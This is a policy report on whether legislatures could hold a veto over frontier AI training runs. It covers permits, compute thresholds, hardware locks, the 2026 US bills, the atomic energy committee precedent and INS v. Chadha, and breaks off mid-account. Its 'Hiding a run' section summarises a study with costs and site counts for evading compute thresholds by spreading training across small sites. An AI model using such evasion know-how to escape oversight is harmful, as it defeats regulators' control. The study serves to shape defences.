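# Legislative committees as holders of a veto over frontier AI training

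## What a veto over an AI training run would act on

A legislative veto over frontier AI training would let a parliament, or one of its committees, stop the computations that produce the most capable AI models. As of December 2026, the US Congress has no such power. It has claimed a say over other dangerous or secret work, including nuclear energy, covert operations and arms sales, through committee refusals, votes of both houses, conditions on public money and confidential notice to a few leaders. Other parliaments have their own versions of these methods. Whether any of them could be applied to AI depends first on what the legislature would refuse and who would have to obey.

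### The run and the companies behind it

A frontier training run uses very large numbers of specialised chips for weeks or months. The software feeds the model text and other data in batches and, after each batch, slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains that training takes more computing than any other part of a model's development. After this run, developers refine the model with further, usually smaller, rounds of training before they release it.

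Engineers measure the size of a training run in operations, meaning single additions or multiplications. A standard formula puts the total at approximately six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the formula gives about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. Developers choose the size of the model and the amount of data before training starts, so they can tell a regulator in advance roughly how large a run will be.

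Private companies carry out these runs. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the US companies with the most advanced models. In the older cases, such as a congressional committee looking into a covert operation, the legislature deals with officials who spend public money and need legal authority to act. A training run needs neither. A statute would have to require government permission for a run before a legislature could share in granting or withholding it. This report uses "keyholder" to mean any person or body whose consent a run needs, by law or by a technical lock, and at present the only keyholder is the company itself.

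### Why share the key

Critics of that arrangement usually object first to the companies. A 2023 open letter called for a pause in training and objected to leaving such important decisions to unelected technology leaders. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), from the sponsors of a bill against new data centres, quotes the letter at length. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, made the same point in September 2026, saying that humanity's future "cannot be left in the hands of a handful of Big Tech oligarchs", the trade outlet MeriTalk reported.

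Giving the decision to the executive answers this complaint but raises another. On 12 June 2026 the Trump administration used its export-control powers to forbid Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice forced Anthropic to withdraw the model from the public altogether. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, leaves open whether the decision was wise, but objects that officials improvised it from powers designed for other purposes and gave the company no due process. In November, the Associated Press reported that the Commerce Department's AI safety staff, nominally independent, were reporting informally to the White House (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026). An executive with the power to stop training runs for good reasons can also misuse it, by stopping a rival's run or by approving a run it wants for itself without proper scrutiny.

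Sastry and colleagues also list the concentration of power among the risks of governing AI through computing hardware, and they include control by several parties among the possible mechanisms. The case for shared consent is still mostly an inference from concerns like these. Most critics of the companies ask for a regulator, which would move control from a company's board to a government department but still leave it with a single body. A legislature is an obvious candidate for a second body whose consent is required, because it includes the executive's opponents as well as its supporters. However, each additional body with a veto can also block or delay a run that ought to go ahead.

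### Three strengths of legislative power

Suppose Congress has passed a law requiring a permit from the Secretary of Commerce for a frontier training run, and the Secretary is ready to sign one.

Under a *binding veto*, the permit would take effect only once a committee or a house of the legislature approved it, or the committee could cancel it afterwards. One body could block or cancel the permit without a new law. Since 1983, the US Supreme Court has interpreted the Constitution as barring Congress from giving a committee this power.

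A *vote of the whole legislature* is much harder for the objectors to win. They would need a majority in both houses and, in the United States, normally the signature of the President, whose own Commerce Secretary wanted to issue the permit.

Legislators with only *influence through information or money* cannot invalidate a permit. They can learn of the run, question the Secretary, make their objections public or cut the regulator's budget. Cutting the budget is a poor way to control a run, because companies pay for their own runs. If the law made permits compulsory, a regulator without staff could not issue any. If review were voluntary, companies would carry on without it.

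A good way to tell which power legislators hold is to ask what happens when they do nothing. If the law requires their consent, the run cannot proceed until they give it. If the law only allows them to disapprove, the run can go ahead once the period for objecting has passed. If they only have a right to information, the run can go ahead whether or not they object.

### A permit tied to a compute threshold

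The simplest way to give a veto effect is to require a permit for training runs above a compute threshold, an amount of computation at which a legal duty begins. Such thresholds already exist in law, and *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) lists the main ones. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, in force from October 2023 to January 2025, required developers to report runs above 10²⁶ operations to the government. The EU's AI Act requires safety evaluations of general-purpose models above 10²⁵, and California's SB 53 requires transparency and incident reporting above 10²⁶. A permit would attach a much heavier duty to the same trigger, since none of the three makes developers ask permission to train.

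How much the veto can do depends on where the threshold is set. Rahman uses estimates from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, that training OpenAI's GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations and training GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵. If the estimates are right, a permit rule set at 10²⁶ would have covered neither model, while a rule set at 10²⁵ would have covered both. Any fixed threshold also becomes outdated. Sastry and colleagues list progress in algorithms and hardware among the limits of this approach, since better methods get more capability out of the same computation, and note that narrow models can be dangerous at low levels of compute. A committee with a veto above the threshold would therefore depend heavily on whoever could change the threshold.

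Developers also keep training models after the main run. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and counts later substantial modifications toward that total, according to the *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). A permit rule would need a similar provision, or a company could get a permit for the first part of a large run and complete the rest without review.

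### An order to a data centre

A government could also act on the data center where the training happens. Sastry and colleagues give four reasons why computing power is easier to govern than data or algorithms. A large run needs thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, so outsiders can detect it. Chips are physical objects, so a supplier can withhold them, whereas training data and finished models are easy to copy and share. Anyone with access to the chips can measure how much computation they do. Finally, only a few companies make them.

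The Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, proposed in March 2026, would prohibit the construction of new AI data centres. This would limit the size of future training runs but would not stop a company from starting one in a data centre it already has. A narrower power would let an official order a data centre operator to suspend a particular computing job. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes the closest proposal in Congress, a bipartisan bill from Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. Lieu's bill is aimed at models that have become dangerous, so it would apply only after a model had been at least partly trained.

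A training run can be stopped halfway without losing most of the work, because training software regularly saves copies of the unfinished model, called checkpoints, to guard against hardware failures. A company ordered to halt would lose whatever it had done since the last checkpoint and would pay for idle chips while it waited. A legislature could therefore realistically ask for a temporary stop. But the company could take the checkpoint to another data centre, perhaps in another country, and resume training there, so an order would have to bind the developer as well as the site.

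### Chips that need several signatures

The most ambitious idea is to build the veto into the hardware. In their 2024 paper, Sastry and colleagues listed "preventing risky training runs via multiparty control" among ways to enforce rules on AI. The chips would not run a large training job until several parties had approved it.

In rough outline, such a design would have the developer write a description of the job, stating how many chips it would use, for how long, and for what purpose. Each keyholder that consents would sign the description with its own secret cryptographic key. The chips, or the low-level software that controls them, would check the signatures and would not run the job without them. If each approval expires after a few days, the keyholders can also stop a run that is under way by declining to sign again.

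The number of signatures required matters more than the number of keyholders. With *n* keyholders and a rule that *m* of them must sign, it takes *n* − *m* + 1 refusals to block a run. Suppose the keyholders are the company, the Commerce Department and a congressional committee. If all three must sign, the committee has a true veto because a single refusal blocks the run. If any two signatures are enough, the company and the department can go ahead without the committee, whose key matters only when the other two disagree.

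The lock would also need a reliable way to tell a frontier training run from thousands of smaller, harmless jobs. This is difficult because a single chip performs a small part of the work and has no direct information about the whole job. The chips already in data centres were not designed to support such a lock.

Sastry and colleagues offered the scheme as an illustration, not a recommendation. They wrote that they differed widely over which of their mechanisms, if any, would be desirable, and warned that some of the ideas in the paper still needed fundamental research. Multiparty control is one of these more speculative ideas. They also wanted any control on computing to exempt small-scale users and include procedural safeguards. Almost three years later, there is no public sign of a commercial AI chip that enforces such signatures. Going by their sponsors' summaries and press accounts,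 the leading US bills of 2026 rely on the older method of letting an official issue an order.

### Hiding a run

All of these controls assume that the authorities know a run is taking place. Rahman, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit research group, tested that assumption in May 2026. He agrees that nobody can hide a frontier-scale data centre, because it is too large and uses too much power. He asks whether a developer could instead spread the chips over many small sites and train over the ordinary internet.

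Until recently, a developer could not have evaded controls by splitting a training run across many small sites, because chips that train one model together must exchange enormous amounts of data. Newer methods reduce this traffic by having each site train its own copy of the model for a number of steps before the sites compress their changes, send them to one another and average them. Rahman built a simulator to estimate how much efficiency this loses, and assumed harsh conditions for the evader: connections of 100 megabits per second, thousands of times slower than those inside a data centre, at most two years to finish, and no site with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The limit on sites comes from the strictest proposal he found, an international agreement that would require owners to register anything larger.

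The simulator multiplies the operations the chips perform by an efficiency factor between 0 and 1, which is the product of several penalties. Letting the copies drift apart between exchanges reduces the factor by about 2 to 10 per cent, and compressing the changes reduces it by about 1 per cent. Averaging across many sites causes the largest loss and can leave as little as 15 per cent of the value of the work. Rahman then applies a further correction because small sites have little memory, which pushes the developer towards a model too small for the amount of training it gets. The last column below includes that correction.

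| Training compute reached | Point of comparison | Small sites | Hardware cost | Compute that would give an equally good model in one efficient data centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | Ban proposed in the international agreement | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act threshold | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 2.1 × 10²⁵ | GPT-4 (estimate) | 101 | $91 million | 7.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 6.6 × 10²⁵ | GPT-5 (estimate) | 2,880 | $2.3 billion | 1.9 × 10²⁵ |
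| 10²⁶ | California SB 53 threshold | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

Rahman concludes that developers could evade all three thresholds with clusters too small to fall under any proposed registration rule. This looks hard to dispute for the lower two, since $31 million is a small sum in this industry and 34 sites of 16 chips each would be easy to overlook.

In the bottom row, the evader buys about 75,000 chips, installs them at 4,706 addresses, and ends up with a model about as good as one trained with 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations in a single data centre. That is the estimated training compute of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. On these figures, scattering the hardware works much better for getting under a legal threshold than for reaching the frontier.

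There are reasons not to rely on this too heavily. Costs fall if the sites can be larger, and an evader today could use much larger ones because the 16-chip limit is only a proposal. The methods are also improving quickly. Rahman raised his assumption about compression from 16-fold to 150-fold after results came out from Covenant-72B, a real distributed run. On the other hand, his figures for the largest runs extrapolate well beyond what anyone has demonstrated.

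His remedies are whistleblowing, chip tracking, forensic accounting and compulsory registration of clusters above set levels of computing power or memory. A legislative committee can refuse only the runs it knows about, so its veto would need an inspectorate, records of who owns the chips, and protection for employees who report secret runs.

### What US law requires in December 2026

US law does not appear to require a company to get permission before starting a frontier training run. The federal duty to report large runs ended in January 2025, when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110. An executive order he issued in June 2026 set up a voluntary programme, led by the National Security Agency, that tests models for offensive cyber capabilities before release. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the June order expressly rules out mandatory licensing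 before deployment.

In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a joint commitment with the White House on independent audits and internal controls. The headline of Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes its force fairly well, and a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) calls the accord nonbinding. The companies have since agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December and to meet January deadlines for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). The auditors may well learn about training runs in progress, but they will have no legal power to stop them.

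State law goes a little further, but toward disclosure rather than a veto over training. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI safety. According to Bullock, all three require developers to publish safety frameworks and documents about each model and to report serious incidents, and Illinois will also require outside audits once its law takes effect. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for a violation. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison that runs to June 2026, found that the more demanding state bills had failed and that those that became law mirrored existing industry practice.

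The June order against Fable 5, which Bullock calls a de facto licensing regime, shows that the executive can take a model off the market at short notice. But the order restricted access to a model that Anthropic had already finished, so it sets no clear precedent for stopping a training run.

### Who could refuse under the bills of 2026

Of the bills now in Congress, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would restrict training the most. Sanders announced it on 3 September with Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat. It would permanently ban the development and deployment of superintelligence. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal body is running and has established rules and a process for reviewing models, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. After the pause, companies would have to submit plans to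 a new Department of Artificial Intelligence before development and get its final approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Companies that broke the rules could face forced dissolution, and individuals up to 20 years in prison.

According to the opening line of MeriTalk's report, the pause would last until Congress sets the safety rules, but according to the sponsors' own summary, the new agency would set them. MeriTalk's version would give legislators a continuing role.

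The ban would also be hard to apply before training, because it covers systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. Nobody can measure that capability until the training has happened, although the planned number of operations can be calculated in advance. The definition may cover products already on sale. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that OpenAI released its Astra model on the day of the announcement, and that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it might qualify as artificial general intelligence.

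The Senate draft is more modest. Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating it in September. Stan, following Reuters, reports that it would create a duty of care for developers of the most advanced models and let the government block the release of those it judged unsafe. A company could challenge the decision in federal court. The reported terms do not cover the start of a training run. The negotiators had not published a text and were still arguing over how much power the government would have and who would run the safety tests.

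The FRONTIER Act falls somewhere between the two. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, led the July version, whose definitions cover training. A company becomes a "frontier developer" once it has *initiated* the training of a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. The bill's text, in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), counts risks from development as well as deployment. It sets the threshold for a catastrophic risk at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The July version also provided for emergency suspension or restriction orders from the Secretary of Commerce.

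Trahan's office revised the FRONTIER Act in November, without Obernolte's formal support. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the revision with two newer proposals: the MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two House Democrats and one Republican. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and contains no binding federal safety standards.

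The SAFE AI Act would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, limit how fast a company's models gain capability or limit the inputs to developing them. Computing power is one such input, so the bill could give CAISI control over the size of training runs. Most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

| Proposal | Who could refuse | What a refusal would reach |
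|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A new federal AI department | Development, through the ban and the pause; later, public deployment |
| Senate draft (September) | The federal government, subject to a court challenge | Release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | A regulator in the Commerce Department | Dangerous models; no permit to begin training in published accounts |
| MONITOR Act | A regulator in the Commerce Department | Release, through a licence |
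| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | The Commerce Secretary and CAISI | Internal and public deployment; the pace and inputs of development |

No published summary or account of these bills mentions giving a congressional committee a vote on a training run or a release. None of the bills was close to becoming law. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

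If one of them did pass, Congress would write the rules and give the decision to a department whose head the President appoints and can dismiss. Members could still hold hearings, set budgets and pass another law, as they can with any department. Only the Senate draft, as reported, lets an outsider, a federal judge, overrule the government's decision, and the company would go to court to get a model released, not to stop one.

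## The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy as a precedent

The AI bills of 2026 would create a regulator and leave Congress with its ordinary powers over it. In 1946, by contrast, Congress created an agency to run the country's nuclear programme and gave one of its own committees, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, an unusually large share in the agency's decisions. The committee lasted until 1977 and was probably the most powerful Congress has ever had. It is the closest American precedent for legislators sharing control of a dangerous technology, although its members mostly used their power to speed up the technology's development.

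### How Congress came to create it

Congress took up atomic energy within a month of the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945. The Congressional Research Service's 2004 history, *9/11 Commission Recommendations*, describes the year of argument that followed. The Truman administration first backed a War Department bill that would have put atomic energy under military control. It changed its mind that November, partly because the bill severely limited the President's power to dismiss the people in charge. A special Senate committee under Brien McMahon, a first-term Democrat from Connecticut, held hearings and wrote an alternative. McMahon's bill created the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency with five members whom the President could remove, and a joint committee of both houses to oversee it. President Truman signed the bill on 1 August 1946.

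Members of Congress barely discussed the joint committee on the floor. They argued about patents and, in the House, about whether the new agency could keep the country's atomic secrets. But some were uneasy about how much power they were giving the agency. Representative Clare Boothe Luce, a Connecticut Republican, disliked its "vast dictatorial domestic powers" but feared the country would be less safe without them. The Congressional Research Service thinks this unease may explain why so many members accepted a strong committee as a counterweight.

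In a 1961 study of the committee, Green and Rosenthal suggested that it was modeled on a wartime arrangement. During the Second World War, the administration hid the cost of developing the bomb in the budgets of several agencies. The chairmen of four congressional committees approved the money and learned the secrets, and the arrangement worked.

### Eighteen members, their staff and their secrets

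The 1946 Act gave the committee nine senators and nine representatives, with no more than five from one party in each group. A motion needed a majority of the eighteen, or ten votes. A party that controlled both houses and held five seats in each group needed all ten of its members to pass a motion on its own. If each party had controlled one house, the committee would have split nine to nine. Control was never divided this way in the committee's thirty years, and the Congressional Research Service regards the effect of divided control on such a committee as unknown. On a committee with power over AI training, a tie would block a training run that needed the committee's consent, but would let the run proceed if the committee only had the power to disapprove it.

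Every bill in either house that dealt mainly with atomic energy went to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. It was the only permanent joint committee of modern times that could send legislation to the floor. It sent the same bill to both houses, and if they passed different versions, its own members negotiated the compromise. Only four of the annual bills authorising the Atomic Energy Commission's work between 1958 and 1977 needed a formal negotiation.

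The Act also required the Commission to keep the committee "fully and currently informed". Herbert Jasper, who studied the committee for Congress in 1975, thought the Commission might have ignored this duty if it had appeared only in a congressional resolution rather than in law. In 1954, Congress extended the duty to the Defense Department's atomic work and required every other agency to supply any information on atomic energy that the committee requested. Congress also let the committee classify its own information, which made it easier to keep other committees out of the field.

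Senator Stuart Symington, a Missouri Democrat, served on the Senate Armed Services Committee for eighteen years without learning how many atomic weapons the military had or where it kept them. He learned both after joining the joint committee in 1971.

The members could also understand the information they received. The committee employed about twenty staff at a time when the law limited most standing committees to four professionals and six clerks. It set its own staff salaries and could borrow people from the agency it oversaw. Members did not have to give up another committee seat to join, so few left, and many came to know the subject well.

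### What the veto covered

Congress added the veto in 1951, five years after it created the committee. At first it applied only to exchanges of restricted atomic data with other countries. The Commission had to send each proposal to the committee and wait thirty days before acting. Only days when Congress was in session counted, so a proposal sent at the start of a long recess could be delayed for months.

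| Date | What Congress added |
|---|---|
| 1946 | Control of all atomic energy bills; the right to be kept informed |
| 1951 | A thirty-day wait before the Commission could exchange restricted data with other countries |
| After 1951 | Advance submission of decisions on classifying information about nuclear materials, agreements for cooperation, long-term electricity contracts and some payments to contractors |
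| 1954 | A requirement that Congress authorise new construction and land purchases by law |
| 1957 | A wider range of work needing that authorisation |
| 1963 | Authorisation for everything the Commission did |

Accounts differ on what the committee could do during the wait. POWER's *Too Dumb to Meter, Part 3*, an extract from Kennedy Maize's critical history of nuclear power, credits it with the authority to nullify proposals. The Congressional Research Service also uses the word "veto", but the 1951 rule it describes was a waiting period. Green and Rosenthal wrote that the purpose was to give the committee "an opportunity to block" an action. On that reading, a proposal went ahead after thirty days unless somebody stopped it. The difference between a veto and a delay matters today because the Supreme Court's decision in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) ended legislative vetoes but left waiting periods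 alone.

The committee often got its way without using the veto. Its members heard about decisions while the Commission was still making them, and they would write the agency's next authorisation bill, so officials had good reason to consult them first. Congressman Craig Hosmer, a California Republican on the committee, complained in 1960 that nobody clearly understood which decisions belonged to the committee and which to the Commission.

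The committee's listed powers do not include a veto over building or testing a weapon, the nearest equivalent of a veto over a frontier training run. From 1954 it had strong control over new plants and laboratories, but through authorisation bills that both houses had to pass. So even this committee could not forbid the most dangerous work on its own.

### Two fights with the Commission's chairs

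The most serious conflict began after Lewis Strauss became chair of the Commission in 1953. Strauss also advised President Eisenhower on atomic energy, and he refused to give the committee some information, saying that his advice to the President was confidential. Senator Clinton Anderson, a New Mexico Democrat who chaired the committee in 1955 and 1956, led the opposition to Strauss. Anderson believed that Congress should take part in the work of executive agencies, and Strauss's refusals angered him.

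Eisenhower offered Strauss another term in 1958, and Strauss declined. To be confirmed, his successor, John McCone, needed the approval of the committee's senators, who gave it only after he assured them that he shared the committee's view of how to run the agency. McCone kept his word, even opposing the President's budget policies to support programmes the committee wanted. The committee won after several years. Its decisive power was over appointments, and a chair in the middle of a term could resist the committee for some time.

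The committee was used to having the final say over any reorganisation of the Atomic Energy Commission's staff, but Dixy Lee Ray, who became the Commission's chair in 1973, reorganised them without consulting it. Some committee members resented this and others admired her for it, and the reorganisation went through. Jasper's study concluded more generally that a united committee almost always prevailed, but that a chair with enough support inside the Commission could beat a divided committee.

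### Whether it restrained the programme

Neither fight was about slowing the nuclear programme. The committee was fairly passive until late 1949, when it began pressing what Green and Rosenthal called a "willing but cautious" Commission to expand. The political scientist H.L. Nieburg, writing in 1962, reported that observers credited the committee with the decision to develop the thermonuclear bomb, with saving the *Nautilus*, the first nuclear submarine, from hostile admirals, and with almost all the progress in civilian nuclear power. Crediting it with the bomb decision is generous, since President Truman formally made that decision in January 1950, but there is little doubt that the committee was pushing for expansion.

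The joint committee also defended the Commission's budget. Once, when the appropriations committees, which decide how much the government spends, attacked that budget, the joint committee kept the Senate in session until dawn to get a compromise the Commission could accept. Green and Rosenthal concluded that if ordinary committees had been in charge, the country would have invested substantially less in atomic energy and its technology would have been less advanced.

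They meant this largely as praise. Maize, who wrote with knowledge of the industry's later troubles, gives much the same account as a criticism. He says that when members were angry with the Commission, they usually thought it was moving too slowly, and that they took care to steer its spending to their own states and districts. The two histories agree closely on the facts despite their writers' opposite sympathies, which makes the finding more convincing.

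The committee insisted on being kept informed, and it slowed the sharing of atomic secrets abroad. These were real limits on the executive, but they protected secrecy and Congress's own role and did little to control the pace or safety of the work. The members all believed in nuclear power, and the committee's formal powers gave them no reason to refuse something they favoured. An AI committee whose members mainly wanted to stay ahead of China could likewise hold a full veto over training runs and approve every one.

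### Why Congress abolished it

Nuclear policy shifted toward electricity after 1954, and over the next two decades commercial reactors brought public arguments about safety. Critics objected that the Commission was supposed to both promote and regulate nuclear power. By the early 1970s, some of the committee's members had doubts, and a few wanted to turn it into a general energy committee.

In 1974, President Ford signed a law that replaced the Commission with two agencies, one to regulate nuclear power and the other to do energy research. The House gave another committee a role in overseeing civilian nuclear energy that autumn. Two years later Common Cause, a public advocacy group, published *Stacking the Deck*, which called the joint committee a "huckster for the nuclear power industry". The House's Democratic majority stripped the committee of its power in January 1977, and both houses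 abolished it on 5 August.

Some evidence supported Common Cause. POWER follows the career of James Ramey, who worked for the Commission, became the committee's executive director in 1956 and returned to the Commission as a commissioner in the 1960s. Chet Holifield, who chaired the committee several times, later lobbied for General Electric, which built reactors. Symington was shocked by how much influence Vice Admiral Hyman Rickover, the champion of nuclear submarines, had over a committee that was supposed to question his spending.

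The committee's enthusiasm for nuclear technology is better explained by how Congress ran it than by industry capture. Its members were already enthusiasts in the late 1940s, before there were commercial reactors or companies selling them. Congress kept appointing people who believed in the technology, let them stay for decades and kept other members from seeing enough to argue with them. The press reported at the time that liberals in the House wanted to slow nuclear development and give more weight to public health and the spread of nuclear weapons. They had to remove the committee before they could restrain the programme.

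### Attempts to copy it

Senator Mike Mansfield, a Montana Democrat, made the first attempt to copy the committee in the early 1950s, while it was still at its height, by proposing a joint committee on intelligence. The CIA objected in a note written in 1953 or 1954, *The Precedent of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy*, that control of executive departments belongs to the executive. It also argued that the new committee would have too little to do, because intelligence needed less than one new law a year, whereas members had introduced more than twenty atomic energy bills in the previous Congress. The committee's staff, it argued, would instead spend their time going over the agency's operations.

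The CIA's last complaint was about secrecy. A newspaper that morning had carried a story about the power of the hydrogen bomb, and its sources were members of the joint committee, including the chairman. The agency was arguing against oversight of itself, and the chairman's disclosure was official, not a typical leak. But the story showed that members of the most secretive committee in Congress would talk about the programme when they chose to. The objection about workload would be weak for AI, which is already the subject of many bills.

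The idea returned in July 2004, when the 9/11 Commission, the independent body that investigated the attacks of September 2001, called congressional oversight of intelligence "dysfunctional". It recommended either a joint committee modelled on the atomic energy one or a single committee in each house with power over both policy and money. It gave few specific reasons for choosing the atomic energy model. The Congressional Research Service supposed that the model appealed because the committee had extraordinary powers and was built for what people saw as an extraordinary challenge.

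Senators John McCain and Joseph Lieberman introduced a bill that would have kept Congress from adjourning until each house had adopted one of the two options. In October the Senate passed its own, milder reorganisation, which did not include the joint committee, and neither did the intelligence bills that the two houses passed that month. The research service identified several difficulties with reviving the model, any of which may have counted against it. The Supreme Court had struck down the legislative veto. The existing intelligence committees already had the same right to be "fully and currently informed" but had gained much less power from it. Most members had left atomic energy to the joint committee because they knew little about it, whereas nearly all cared about terrorism.

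The research service also found that Congress had not designed the atomic energy committee to be so powerful. The committee's power came as much from its members' personalities and from circumstances as from its legal powers. Nieburg explained it by the executive's inability or unwillingness to push back. If that is right, a Congress that copied the 1946 Act word for word might not get the same committee.

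### The AI committees proposed in 2026

Several Democrats have nevertheless asked for a committee dedicated to AI. On 29 September 2026, Senator Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico said Congress needed a dedicated institution to keep pace with the technology (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). A select committee is a panel that one house sets up for a particular subject, usually for a limited time.

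Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona has been more specific about powers. In a press release from his office, *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*, he asks for a committee with members and leaders from both parties, the power to subpoena, and a duty to recommend legislation. It would start work with the new Congress in January and hold hearings on subjects from national security to jobs and children's safety.

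Gioino (2026) reports in *Newly reelected Sen. John Hickenlooper sketches Democrats' AI line* that the Colorado senator would regulate frontier models like nuclear weapons and airplanes. His proposed committee, however, is much less like the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. In a 19 November letter to Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, the rivals to lead the Senate's new Democratic majority, Hickenlooper (2026) suggested considering a select committee with "power and resources" that would complement the existing ones.

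Van Hollen, of Maryland, replied with a plan for a bipartisan joint committee (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). The committee would draw on a range of experts and develop legislation, while existing committees kept their oversight of the AI sector. He would also revive the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technical questions until 1995. In *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, the Center for American Progress argues for a joint committee on narrower grounds. The think tank is worried about automated AI research, in which AI systems develop their successors, and considers the threat urgent enough for Congress to act decisively.

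Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, wants Congress to appoint a bipartisan commission instead, with members from government and the private sector, and cites the 9/11 Commission as a precedent. Such a commission could work out a policy that both parties accept. But it could only make recommendations, and Congress ignored the 9/11 Commission's proposal for a joint committee.

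Gallego's list of powers does not include a veto, and neither Hickenlooper's letter nor Giella's account of Van Hollen's plan mentions one. None of the three includes the exclusive control over bills that made the atomic energy committee so hard to get around. The obvious reason is political, since Van Hollen himself argues that AI touches every standing committee in the Senate, and a committee with exclusive control would take work from all of them. The atomic energy committee had only one subject to itself, and the House Appropriations Committee still regarded it as an "irresponsible newcomer".

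A select committee would also lack the Joint Committee's legal right to information. The Senate can create a select committee by its own vote, but placing agencies or companies under a general duty to report to it takes a law, which normally needs the President's signature. The duty would also have to reach further than it did in 1946, when the agency that reported to the committee ran the programme itself. Congress would have to require AI companies to report their training runs to a regulator, and the regulator to report them to the committee.

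Senate Democrats were still debating how to act quickly on AI when the Associated Press published *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026) on 20 November. Their choice depends partly on who leads them. On 23 November, Giella cited a count in which 16 senators supported Schumer, six supported Van Hollen, three others opposed Schumer and about 31 were undecided or unclear. Schumer's spokesperson said Schumer had been working for months with the incoming committee chairs on comprehensive legislation, which does not need a new committee. Gallego was still pressing for a select committee on 25 November, according to The Phoenix Focal's *Gallego Calls for Ban on Self-Learning AI, Pre-Release Safety Tests* (2026).

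Democrats take control of both houses of Congress, and gain the power to subpoena, on 3 January 2027. Hendrix and Jackson (2026) are keeping a list of the AI inquiries that members have promised in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker of the House, has already announced an inquiry into the chipmaker Nvidia and the Commerce Department, which most of the 2026 bills would put in charge of frontier AI.

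## Why a congressional committee cannot hold a binding veto today

The senators who proposed AI committees in 2026 did not ask for the committees to have the power to refuse training runs, and under current law Congress could not have granted it. Since 1983, the Supreme Court has held that Congress can change the rights of people outside it only by passing a measure through both houses (bicameralism) and giving the President the chance to sign or veto it (presentment). A committee's refusal goes through neither step. The rule comes from a case about one man's deportation, and later courts have applied it to several of the ways Congress might try to get around it.

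### A bargain with President Hoover

The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Mechanisms for Agency Oversight After INS v. Chadha* (2026) traces the legislative veto to 1932, when Herbert Hoover wanted authority to reorganise the federal government. In exchange, he offered to let either house of Congress reject a plan by its own vote, without his signature. According to Postell (2026), in *Chevron and Chadha*, Congress rejected every plan Hoover submitted. Within a year Hoover was questioning whether the arrangement was constitutional.

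Herbert Hoover's Attorney General, William Mitchell, was especially critical of a proposal to let a committee block tax refunds. Mitchell thought it would give legislators a share in executing the law, which is the executive's job. Later presidents often accepted vetoes by a whole house of Congress in exchange for new powers, but they regularly denounced vetoes by committees.

Congress kept adding both kinds of veto because they let it delegate broad authority and still block particular uses of it. By one count, Congress put 295 veto provisions in 196 laws between 1932 and 1975, more than half of them in the last six years of that period.

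### The vote against Chadha

Jagdish Rai Chadha, who was of Indian descent and grew up in Kenya, came to the United States in 1966 as a student with a British passport. By the time his visa expired in 1972, neither Kenya nor Britain would take him as a citizen. The Supreme Court's *INS v. Chadha* (1983) describes what followed.

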